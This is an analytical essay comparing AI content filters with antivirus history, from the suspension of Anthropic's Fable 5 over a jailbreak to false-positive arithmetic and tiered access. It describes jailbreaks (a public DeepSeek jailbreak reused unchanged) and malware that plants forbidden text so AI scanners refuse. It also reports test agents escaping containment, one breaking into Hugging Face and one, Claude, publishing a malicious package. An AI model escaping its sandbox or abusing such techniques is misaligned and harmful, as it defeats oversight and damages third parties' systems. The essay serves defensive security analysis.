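Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company said that a general rule of recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases by leading developers. It had aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and to catch the successful ones through monitoring, and had never promised a perfect filter.

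After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said the researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

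Anthropic's defense rests on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable's classifiers block on purpose. If cybersecurity requests were lined up from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, a filter with no margin would start blocking where they become ambiguous, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic starts blocking earlier, and for Fable it started much earlier than for any previous model. A jailbreak that slightly moves the point where blocking starts therefore lets through only requests from the margin, which are probably harmless. A more serious jailbreak allows a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the mildest group.

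This is a reasonable way to design a filter, but outsiders will inevitably see the model do something that the filter normally blocks, and they may not know or care that the developer considered it harmless. The government treated a breach of the margin as a breach of the filter. If developers have to repair every such breach, each repair will tend to block more harmless requests, and developers will need a second margin to protect the first.

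#### Outside criticism

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work, and they needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for the controls to end, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop.

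The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence of what the technique could have achieved on harder targets, where Fable's abilities would exceed those of Haiku 4.5. Known and planted flaws are easy targets by design. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while the NSA apparently thought the guardrails could be removed. Neither has published a test on hard targets that would settle the question. Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's invitation.

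#### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

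According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners.

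Anthropic said that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and hands them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users had already complained that the original Fable was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris pointed out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so the size of the harm is hard to judge.

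The 99% figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gave no result for variants of it. Peng and colleagues found that even a well-trained update worked less well on modified attacks.

Nineteen days passed between the order and Fable's return, but much of that time was spent reviewing evidence and negotiating, so training the classifier may have taken far less. When an antivirus product misses a new virus, customers keep using the product while the vendor prepares a signature. Few would accept losing it for 19 days. A developer whose model may go offline after one reported bypass has a strong incentive to block too much.

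### A public jailbreak left in place

A month before Fable's release, FAR.AI published a test of a model whose developer apparently had no working update process for jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. It refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes to use. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

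The test measured the model's trained refusal rather than a content filter. But Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have put a filter in front of the model. The public jailbreak was a fixed piece of text, so even a simple signature could have blocked the unchanged version. An attacker would soon have altered the text, but DeepSeek's service did not require even that small effort.

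Copies of the model that people have downloaded can't be repaired this way. DeepSeek can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. Bilge and Dumitraş found something similar in ordinary software. When their study ended, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied were still detecting attacks, in some cases years after disclosure. Old attacks stay useful for as long as vulnerable copies remain, so a defender can't safely retire an old signature.

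### Few harmful requests among millions

Every update that blocks more attacks risks blocking more harmless requests, which far outnumber attacks. Suppose a filter handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it detects 95% of the harmful requests, it catches 950. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

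In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the harmful share of everything blocked is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the result depends much more on *f* than on *d*. The table starts from the same invented traffic and shows the effect of improving each one.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocks |
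|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 950 | about 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 990 | about 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.005% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

Raising the detection rate to 99% catches 40 more harmful requests and doesn't change the number of false alarms. Catching those 40 may still matter a great deal if any of them could contribute to a biological weapon. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the percentages don't measure.

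The number of false alarms also limits how a developer can respond to a flag. If it banned every account that the first filter in the table flagged, it would ban roughly 50 innocent users for each guilty one, assuming one request per account. Reviewing each flagged request for five minutes would take employees more than 4,000 hours. These are good reasons to add a second automatic check. If that check confirmed 95% of the harmful requests flagged and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about 900 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones would remain blocked. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a harmless request that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely to be flagged by another.

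Anthropic's system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which flagged 0.05% of real traffic, would flag about 5,000 of these 10 million requests. At least 4,000 of those would be false alarms, because only 1,000 of the requests are harmful. That is about a tenth of the number in the first row. The true share of harmful requests on Anthropic's service may be very different from 1 in 10,000.

A low false positive rate is hard even to measure. Swanda and colleagues point out that the labels on harmless test prompts must be wrong less often than the filter is allowed to be. If people mislabel one prompt in 200, their labels are too inaccurate to verify a false positive rate of one in 2,000.

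### McAfee's update of April 2010

Antivirus vendors face the same arithmetic, but their worst false alarms came from faulty updates. On 21 April 2010, McAfee shipped a routine daily update that misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run background services, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the product quarantined or deleted the file, and the computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Affected customers included hospitals, universities and police forces.

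McAfee said the fault had reached less than 0.5% of its business customers. Its testing had not covered the affected combination of Windows and its own product. Afterwards it promised stricter testing of any update that touched critical system files, and a list of known good files that its product should not remove.

A single wrong signature did so much damage because the same file was on so many machines. Content filters usually make their mistakes on requests that have little in common, which makes the errors less dramatic but harder to prevent. An antivirus vendor can keep a copy of every important Windows file and scan the whole collection before each release. The Michigan computers, for instance, ran only 1,300 different programs in a month. People rarely phrase a question to a chatbot in exactly the same way, so a filter developer can test an update only on a sample of harmless requests.

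Swanda and colleagues cite disasters of this kind as a reason for releasing updates in stages. One of their examples is CrowdStrike's July 2024 update, which crashed millions of Windows machines, though because of a defective data file rather than a false alarm. They also say that the need for very low false positive rates limits how much detectors can catch in practice.

Antivirus vendors have an incentive to set permissive thresholds. A customer may never find out that a product missed a new virus, and if she does, she will mostly blame the attacker. But if the product disables her computer, she will blame the vendor, and so will thousands of other customers at the same time. A cautious vendor will therefore let some doubtful files through and wait for better evidence. It will also test updates for longer, which gives new malware more time to spread.

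We should therefore expect filters for dangerous subjects to have stricter thresholds than antivirus products, because the vendor can reverse a filter's mistakes more easily. A wrongly blocked question doesn't break anyone's computer, and the developer can restore the previous filter on its servers within minutes. The record so far fits this prediction. Up to one in 20 Fable sessions fell back to a weaker model at launch, and Anthropic then made the filter stricter. An antivirus product that interfered with one working session in 20 would quickly lose its customers.

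### Malware that provokes a refusal

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. Many software teams now have a language model read unfamiliar code and report whether it is malicious. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (June 2026), by David Cohen of the security company JFrog, describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through public packages of JavaScript code. The attackers had put text on a forbidden subject in the file, above the malicious code. The text had no effect on the program but was meant to trigger the safety filter of any language model that read the file, so that the model would refuse to continue.

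This attack only needed the scanner to give no verdict, whereas most attacks on AI scanners try to get a verdict of "clean". Some automated systems treat a missing verdict as if the scanner had found nothing. The attack causes a false positive in the content filter, which blocks a defender's legitimate request to analyse a file because of something the attacker put in it.

JFrog's Cohen gave the file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malware. In some blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the safeguard removed its answer. The test covered only one file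 at one time, and developers may have changed their filters since, but it suggests that the systems with the most cautious safeguards were the easiest to stop.

ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, found the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine by the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099. It named the technique GuardBreaker. The script was meant to install a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET did not establish that the decoy text had fooled any scanner, but its presence suggests that the attackers expected to face one. In another case, researchers found a package padded with a huge amount of repetitive text, apparently to exceed what a language model can read at once. Virus writers exploited the time limits of emulators in much the same way.

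A wider safety margin makes this attack easier, since more kinds of text will trigger the filter. Developers could reduce the problem by distinguishing a user's request for dangerous information from a request contained in a file, but a filter that always ignored the contents of files would let other attackers hide their requests there. Companies that use AI scanners have a simpler remedy. Cohen and ESET both advise them never to count a refusal as a pass, and to send the file to another kind of scanner or to a person instead. Cohen adds that text written to manipulate a scanner is itself evidence that a file is malicious. JFrog's sample also had other suspicious features that a conventional scanner could detect, such as an installation script in a package that should not have needed one.

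## Protection outside the detector

In the last quarter of 2012, Microsoft's free removal tool cleaned malware off 11.3 of every 1,000 Windows XP computers it scanned. The rate was less than one in 1,000 on Windows 8, which had just gone on sale, according to Alyias, Henry and colleagues (2013), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14*. Unlike earlier versions, Windows 8 came with antivirus software already running. It was also harder to break into. If that mattered more than the antivirus software, content filters may follow the same course, with the largest gains coming from controls around the detector, such as account checks and restricted access.

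### How much antivirus software explains

In the second half of 2012, computers without up-to-date antivirus software were infected 5.5 times as often as computers with it. The software probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Some malware switches antivirus software off, so missing protection can be a result of infection as well as a cause. Some people also turn protection off to run tools for pirating software, which often come bundled with malware. On Windows 8, where most people without protection had probably turned it off themselves, the ratio was 16.2, compared with 3.7 on XP. In South Korea, where two malware families hit protected and unprotected computers about equally, the ratio was only 1.6.

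The operating system made a large difference too. Microsoft's *New cybersecurity report details risk of running unsupported software* (2013) reports that in the first half of 2013, between 12% and 20% of computers on each supported version of Windows encountered malware, but XP's infection rate was six times that of Windows 8.

A rough calculation shows how much of that gap antivirus coverage could explain. In late 2012, about 24% of all the computers scanned lacked up-to-date protection, compared with about 8% of those running Windows 8. If protection cut infections by a factor of 5.5 everywhere, the ratio of the two average infection rates would be

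(0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 5.5) / (0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 5.5) ≈ 1.5.

That is far short of six. Windows 8's built-in defenses against software flaws probably account for much of the rest, but its antivirus software may also have been better than what XP users had, and people who buy new computers may be more careful.

The effect of patching is just as hard to isolate. In the two years after Microsoft stopped updating Windows XP Service Pack 2, the infection rate on computers running it was 66% higher than on those running Service Pack 3, which still received updates. But people who didn't install Service Pack 3, a free upgrade, may have taken other risks as well.

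The clearest evidence comes from Autorun, a Windows feature that could start a program automatically when someone plugged in a USB stick. Worms used it to spread, and Microsoft restricted it on older versions of Windows in February 2011. By May, infections per scanned computer had fallen by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). There was no control group, but the fall was large and quick. Attackers kept distributing Autorun worms, and antivirus products kept blocking them, even on computers where the worms could no longer run. Counts of blocked attacks can therefore exaggerate how much a detector achieves.

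Later declines are harder to explain. The share of computers that encountered malware each month ranged from about 5% to 7% in 2017 and fell to just above 4% in 2018. Microsoft lists the spread of Windows 10 and of its built-in antivirus software as "potential reasons". Ransomware encounters fell by about 60% between March 2017 and December 2018. Microsoft's researchers suspect that people had become more cautious and kept better backups, which made extortion less profitable.

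### Judging a download by its history

*CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a system Google built for the Chrome browser that judged downloads without reading their contents. Chrome first compared the download's address with a list of known malicious sites, then checked whether the site or the publisher was on a list of trusted ones. These two checks settled about 70% of downloads inside the browser. For the rest, Chrome sent Google the file's fingerprint and size, any digital signature, and the addresses it came from. Google's server then looked up how often files from the same site or network had turned out to be malicious.

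The server also warned users about unknown files. A file counted as unknown if Google had never analysed it, no trusted publisher had signed it, and neither the file nor its site was popular. This rule works well against polymorphism, because a malware author who alters every copy and keeps changing websites escapes signatures and lists of bad sites but never builds up a good reputation. Of the sites that served unknown files on one day in November 2012, 74% no longer appeared in users' requests the next day.

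Between February and July 2012, CAMP protected about 200 million people and caught about 5 million malware downloads a month that Google's list of malicious sites had missed. Because most downloads are harmless, its overall accuracy was 98.6% even though it caught about 70% of malware. Its false positive rate was usually around 1%. If that rate held for all 8 to 10 million requests a day, 80,000 to 100,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 daily warnings would have counted as false positives, though some of those were probably correct warnings about malware that Google's reference system had missed.

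Rajab and colleagues also tested four antivirus products on about 8,400 files the same day CAMP flagged them. The best product flagged 25% of the files, and all four together flagged less than 40%. The products had fresh signatures but no network access, so they could not use their makers' cloud lookups. Customers may have been better protected.

CAMP still depended on a detector. Another Google system ran files in virtual machines and labelled them, and CAMP used those labels to determine which sites were bad. Mistakes in the labels could spread into CAMP's reputations.

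### Approved programs and known publishers

An allowlist goes further and lets a computer run only approved programs. Rajab and colleagues thought that this could work inside a company, but that nobody could keep a list of all the harmless software in the world. App stores are a compromise in which the store checks each program and users choose from its catalogue.

Google's *Android Security 2016 Year in Review* reports that by the end of 2016, fewer than 0.71% of all Android devices had a harmful app installed, compared with 0.05% of those that used only Google's store. *Android Security 2018 Year in Review* gives 0.08% for store-only devices two years later. Google runs the store it is reporting on, and people who install apps from elsewhere may be less cautious in general, so the roughly 14-fold gap in 2016 can't all be attributed to the store.

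Google is now extending identity checks to developers outside its store. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, justifies this with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from outside sources than on Google Play. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the rules apply worldwide from January 2027 and that anyone installing an app from an unverified developer will have to wait 24 hours. Privacy and free-software groups object that the checks give Google control over apps it does not distribute and that fees and paperwork will discourage volunteers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate*.

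Identity checks also fail when an attacker takes over a trusted source. The Petya ransomware outbreak of June 2017 began when attackers hijacked the update system of a popular Ukrainian accounting program and used it to send malware to the program's customers.

### Counterparts for language models

Most of these controls have a counterpart that model developers already use or could use.

| On a computer | For a language model | Main cost |
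|---|---|---|
| File reputation | Account history and bans | Suspicion of people with unusual but legitimate work |
| Code signing and developer checks | Identity checks on users | Loss of anonymity |
| Allowlists | Looser filters for vetted users | Exclusion of everyone else |
| Recording a program's behaviour | Reviewing patterns across conversations | Storage of private conversations |
| Sandboxing and restricted features | Limits on what an agent may do | Less useful agents |
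| Built-in antivirus and automatic patching | Filters that the provider runs and updates | False alarms that users cannot switch off |

Account history can make a mediocre signal much more useful. Suppose a million ordinary users each send 200 harmless requests a month, and a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them. About 95,000 users will get at least one flag, but if flags fall at random, only about 150 will get three or more. Someone who makes 200 attempts at an attack will almost certainly get at least three, even if the filter flags only a tenth of the attempts.

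The filter doesn't flag users at random, however. A toxicologist may trigger it every day, so a rule that works for most people will single her out. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts unless identity checks stop them. A provider could apply CAMP's rule for unknown files to new accounts and restrict them until they have some history, but this would also restrict honest newcomers.

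Reviewing several conversations together can also catch mosaic prompts, which split a harmful request across conversations. Microsoft's incident responders made a similar recommendation for computers after investigating attacks on financial companies in which state-backed intruders sometimes went unnoticed for more than 100 days. They concluded that ordinary antivirus software might miss such attacks, so companies needed to monitor activity on each machine, which Microsoft sells tools to do.

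Users lose more privacy with language models than they did with CAMP. Chrome never sent Google the file itself and handled most downloads locally. A provider that wants to compare conversations has to store what people wrote, which may include their medical problems or their employer's secrets.

### Different access for different people

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, are the clearest example of tiered access. In effect, Anthropic has an allowlist of people, which is much easier to maintain than a list of harmless requests. It lets the company set a strict filter for the public without denying the model to every professional.

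*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar programme at OpenAI. Verified security workers get fewer refusals from the classifiers on approved tasks, and a smaller group can use a more permissive model under closer monitoring. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on extra account security. This is sensible because anyone who took over a verified account would gain its privileges, as the Petya attackers gained the accounting company's.

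People outside the trusted group can't use Fable for some legitimate security work. Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems, among the activities that Fable blocks, and acknowledges that these activities are part of security professionals' daily work. It expects to keep blocking them until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

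Governments may also want to choose who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Trump administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a scramble to join the government's early-access programme and uncertainty about it outside the administration. A company would find it hard to challenge its exclusion without knowing how to qualify.

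### Limits on what an agent can do

Restricting an AI agent, like restricting Autorun, removes an opportunity for attack whether or not anyone detects the attempt. If an agent can't send email, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can't make it email the user's files to a stranger.

Such limits have to hold in practice. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026*, from the research arm of a security company, describes two failures during tests. OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking abilities, with its safety refusals reduced, in an environment whose only outside connection was a relay for downloading software packages. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the relay, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

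Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Unlike OpenAI, which had built a flawed barrier, Anthropic had no barrier in place. Neither company's case is much evidence of how often agents escape in ordinary use, but both show that developers can't safely relax a filter just because they believe an agent is contained.

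### Where the comparison fails

#### Harm that nobody can clean up

Microsoft's infection rates count computers that its tool has cleaned. An antivirus product that misses a virus at first can often remove it later, and a company with good backups can restore files that ransomware has encrypted. Dangerous instructions can't be taken back once someone has read them, and banning that person only prevents further answers. Late detection is therefore less useful to a model provider than to an antivirus company, at least when one answer is enough to do harm.

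#### Users who go elsewhere

An antivirus product that stops an attack protects the computer's owner even if the attacker then finds another victim, but a filter that refuses a dangerous request achieves much less if the user can get the same answer from another model.

According to Anthropic, other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, were good enough in the case that led to Fable's suspension. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

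F5 Labs cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Many open-weight models are also easier to misuse. In F5's rankings of 31 models, the open-weight GLM-5.2 came fourth for capability and 24th for security. But the lowest security score went to a closed model, xAI's Grok 4.5.

A four-month lead suggests that a filter on a leading model often delays access to a capability without preventing it. The delay can help in cybersecurity, where defenders may use the time to fix their software. It helps less in biology, where there may be no equivalent of a patch. The four-month figure is also an average, and the lead varies by subject. Some attackers also lack the hardware and skill to run a large open model.

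Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can already find the flaw.

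Legitimate users also switch models when hosted ones refuse their requests. After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attacker's code, but the leading hosted models refused to process it, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The refusals delayed defenders during an emergency and probably did nothing to hinder an attacker.

#### Advantages for the defender

Once malware runs, it does its damage without further help. A person with a harmful answer still has to understand it, obtain materials or access, and carry out the plan without being caught. Each step gives other people a chance to intervene, so a successful jailbreak is much less likely to end in harm than a successful infection. But the harm happens out of the provider's sight. Microsoft could count infections by scanning computers, while a model provider has no comparable way to count the answers that have contributed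 to an attack.

A new filter on a hosted model also covers every user at once, so no one is left on an old version like the people who kept running XP with an old service pack. About one Windows 8 computer in 13 lacked working antivirus protection, even though Windows 8 included it. Users of a hosted model can't remove the provider's filter, although anyone running an open-weight model can remove any filter that comes with it.

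### The case for better classifiers

Anthropic calls classifiers a "particularly important" part of Fable's protection. One reason is that a dangerous answer can't be recalled, so a control that stops it in advance is more useful than one that identifies the user afterwards. Trained refusal also works before the answer is given, but jailbreaks often defeat it.

Many of the controls outside the classifier still depend on it. A provider usually needs the classifier's flags to decide which accounts to review, just as CAMP needed another detector's labels to identify bad sites. A better classifier therefore also improves account reviews and bans, while a poor one directs reviewers to the wrong accounts.

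The best measurements also support this side. On one system, the UK AI Security Institute took far longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other subjects. Account rules presumably didn't differ by subject, so the stronger safeguards around biology probably made the difference. But these tests measure how hard the safeguards are to beat, so they would reveal little about the value of bans or identity checks.

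Anthropic's two accounts of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards likewise mention access controls and monitoring but give a success rate only for the new classifier, 99%. The company's decisions fit the prediction better than its figures do. It restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos rather than trust even its strongest filter to make them safe for the public.

The prediction is most plausible for harms that take many steps, such as a long hacking campaign, because attackers leave a trail and there is time to review their accounts. It is weakest where a single answer could do most of the damage. Identity checks could still keep some dangerous people from using the model, but once one of them has an account, only the classifier and the model's own refusal can prevent that answer.

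## How antivirus detection rates were disputed

Between 2012 and 2016, published figures for how well antivirus software worked varied widely. Test labs regularly reported that products stopped 100% of malware. Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, said antivirus stopped 45% of attacks, and BlackBerry's *The Hidden Cost of Pay to Play AV Testing* (2016) quoted his figure to discredit the labs' scores. Imperva's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions* (2012) reported that antivirus stopped less than 5% of new viruses. The figures differ mainly because people measured different things, but many of those people also had something to sell. Developers and customers now need detection rates for content filters, and most of what distorted the antivirus figures could distort those too.

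### Samples that every vendor already had

The WildList was a monthly list of viruses that volunteers had seen spreading among real users. A virus entered the main part of the list only after at least two volunteers had reported it. The trade magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected every sample on the list without flagging any clean file.

The industry agreed on the WildList's samples, so results based on them were hard to dispute. But the samples were old. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) reports that each list came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and that some testers used a list that was already three months old to give vendors time to catch up. In early 2007 the list gained about 20 samples a month, while Marx and Dessmann's lab, AV-TEST, received about 225,000 new malicious files. Variants of the same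 malware account for much of that gap. But the WildList also left out malware that did not copy itself, and by one vendor's count 83% of new malware was Trojans, which do not copy themselves.

Most of the volunteers worked for antivirus companies. The May 2007 list named 84 volunteers, but only 11 had reported anything that month. Marx and Dessmann speculated that a company would not report a virus its own product missed, which would make the test easier. Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007), which defended the list, conceded that companies might over-report viruses their competitors missed, which would make the test harder for everyone else. It also conceded that an outbreak confined to one region might not get the two reports it needed.

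Antivirus researchers and testers met in Reykjavik in May 2007 to discuss testing. They agreed almost unanimously that the WildList was "no longer useful as a metric" of protection, according to *AV industry commments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007). The Austrian test lab AV-Comparatives recalls that most of the vendors' technical staff admitted there that the list was popular because the tests were easy to pass and a 100% score was good for marketing.

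Trend Micro announced the following year that it would leave the VB100. Its chief technologist for malware, Raimund Genes, called the VB100 a "20th Century test" in The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008). Virus Bulletin tested products without an internet connection, so the test measured pattern matching but not newer methods such as blocking suspicious behaviour. Genes also complained that, to pass, vendors had to keep old signatures in their databases, which slowed their products. Trend Micro had done badly in recent rounds, though Genes said it would have made the same criticisms anyway.

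John Hawes (2008), who worked on the VB100 tests, replied in *A commitment to quality and reliability* that critics had misunderstood their purpose. He wrote that the tests checked whether a vendor was competent, which was useful when criminals were selling fake antivirus software. They did not rank products or estimate how much malware they would catch. Vendors already had the samples, so they should pass, and a long record of passes meant more than any single result.

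This is a good defense of the test but not of the way vendors advertised it. The rule that a product had to catch everything also made single results erratic. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed one 2008 round, including those from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. The April 2008 WildList had 678 samples. If a product had an independent 99.9% chance of detecting each one, it would detect them all only about half the time (0.999^678 ≈ 0.51). One of two nearly identical products could win the award while the other failed, and two products that both won could differ greatly in how well they handled new malware.

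From August 2011, Virus Bulletin used an extended WildList that included Trojans, according to the security company Cyren. Its later rules, which TechSupportAlert's *VB100* reproduces, were looser, requiring 99.5% detection and allowing false positives on up to 0.01% of clean files.

Public collections of jailbreaks are the closest thing content filters have to a WildList. Developers can train on these collections, so a high score on them shows competence in Hawes's sense but is weak evidence of how a filter will handle an unpublished jailbreak.

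### Viruses made for the test

Testers who want unfamiliar samples can make their own. In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested how well 12 products coped with viruses not yet in their signature databases. It worked with a security consultancy to create 5,500 variants from six categories of known viruses, and ran them in a lab. In Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*, Evon Beckford, who directed electronics testing for the magazine's publisher, said that nobody would need prediction if signature updates were instantaneous, but that they aren't.

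Antivirus companies united against the test. Hawes said in Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) that the industry had always strongly opposed creating malware for any purpose, and that enough new viruses appeared every day without testers adding more. The virus expert Joe Wells, quoted in Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing*, objected that nobody outside the project had confirmed that the altered viruses worked. If an altered virus can no longer run or spread, a product that ignores it has made no mistake, but the test counts a miss. Wells thought a second lab should have checked the samples.

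Seltzer (2006), in *Ethics and Virus Testing*, noted that Consumer Reports had tested antivirus software with lab-made viruses, which many reviewers had only considered doing. In eWeek's *The Malware Testing Standards Problem*, he defended the idea of using such viruses to test heuristics, but not the way the magazine had carried out its test, which he had not read. He said he would have liked to see real viruses tested as well.

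Wells's objection seems stronger than the ethical one, because a lab can contain its samples but can't correct a score based on viruses that don't work. The test also had fewer independent samples than its total of 5,500, because one good rule for a category could catch hundreds of related variants at once.

Marx and Dessmann proposed a way to test products on unfamiliar malware without creating any. A tester could, for example, load the updates that a vendor had released by the end of May and test the product against the malware that had been spreading that month. The vendor could not have prepared for the list of May's malware, because the WildList organisation would not publish it until July. The antivirus industry continued to object to creating malware for tests. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) counts this among practices that had "long been flagged with a red light",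 and reports that the practice was coming back.

People who test content filters never adopted this taboo, and red teamers regularly invent jailbreaks. They do face Wells's problem, since a disguised request that gets past the filter is harmless if the model can't understand it. Anthropic dealt with this in its contests by counting an answer only if it had enough detail.

### Testing only part of the product

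Imperva's figure of less than 5% came from a study it ran with students from the Technion in Israel. They submitted just over 80 malware samples to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and tracked more than 40 products. Hardly any of the products detected a new virus at first, and some vendors took up to four weeks to add detection for it.

VirusTotal runs each vendor's scanning engine on a file that nobody has opened. The full product may also block the website the file came from or stop the program once it starts behaving suspiciously. VirusTotal "doesn't exercise all the layers of functionality" in a modern product, according to a paper quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AV ‘provides insufficient protection’ claims new report*. Rik Ferguson of Trend Micro likewise said that Imperva had not exposed the products to threats as users would meet them.

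Imperva's Rob Rachwald acknowledged "the limitations of our methodology" but argued that the real flaw was in the antivirus model, according to Digital Powering's *Imperva Tilts With Security Vendors Over Anti-Virus Study* (2012). ESET replied in WeLiveSecurity's *Imperva, VirusTotal and whether AV is useful* (2013) that VirusTotal had objected to this use of its reports, and that Imperva had changed its position after the first criticism. The New York Times and The Register nevertheless repeated the original figures.

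The critics were right that Imperva had not measured protection. Its figure is better read as a lower limit for those 80 samples, and the study doesn't show how much higher the complete products would have scored. The choice of samples probably mattered too. Oberheide and colleagues, who also ran files through antivirus engines on a central server, had found a detection rate about ten times as high for day-old malware. Imperva's finding about delays is more believable because it fits the lag of several weeks that Oberheide and colleagues measured for McAfee.

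The same mistake is easy to make with content filters. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation filter did far better on answers than on encoded requests, so testing it only on requests would have underrated it.

### Copied verdicts

A tester has to decide which files are malicious before scoring any antivirus product. An easy method is to count a file as malware if enough scanners already flag it, but this rewards vendors for agreeing with one another. Marx and Dessmann mentioned in 2007 that quite a few companies added detection for a file once enough competitors detected it, without analysing the file themselves.

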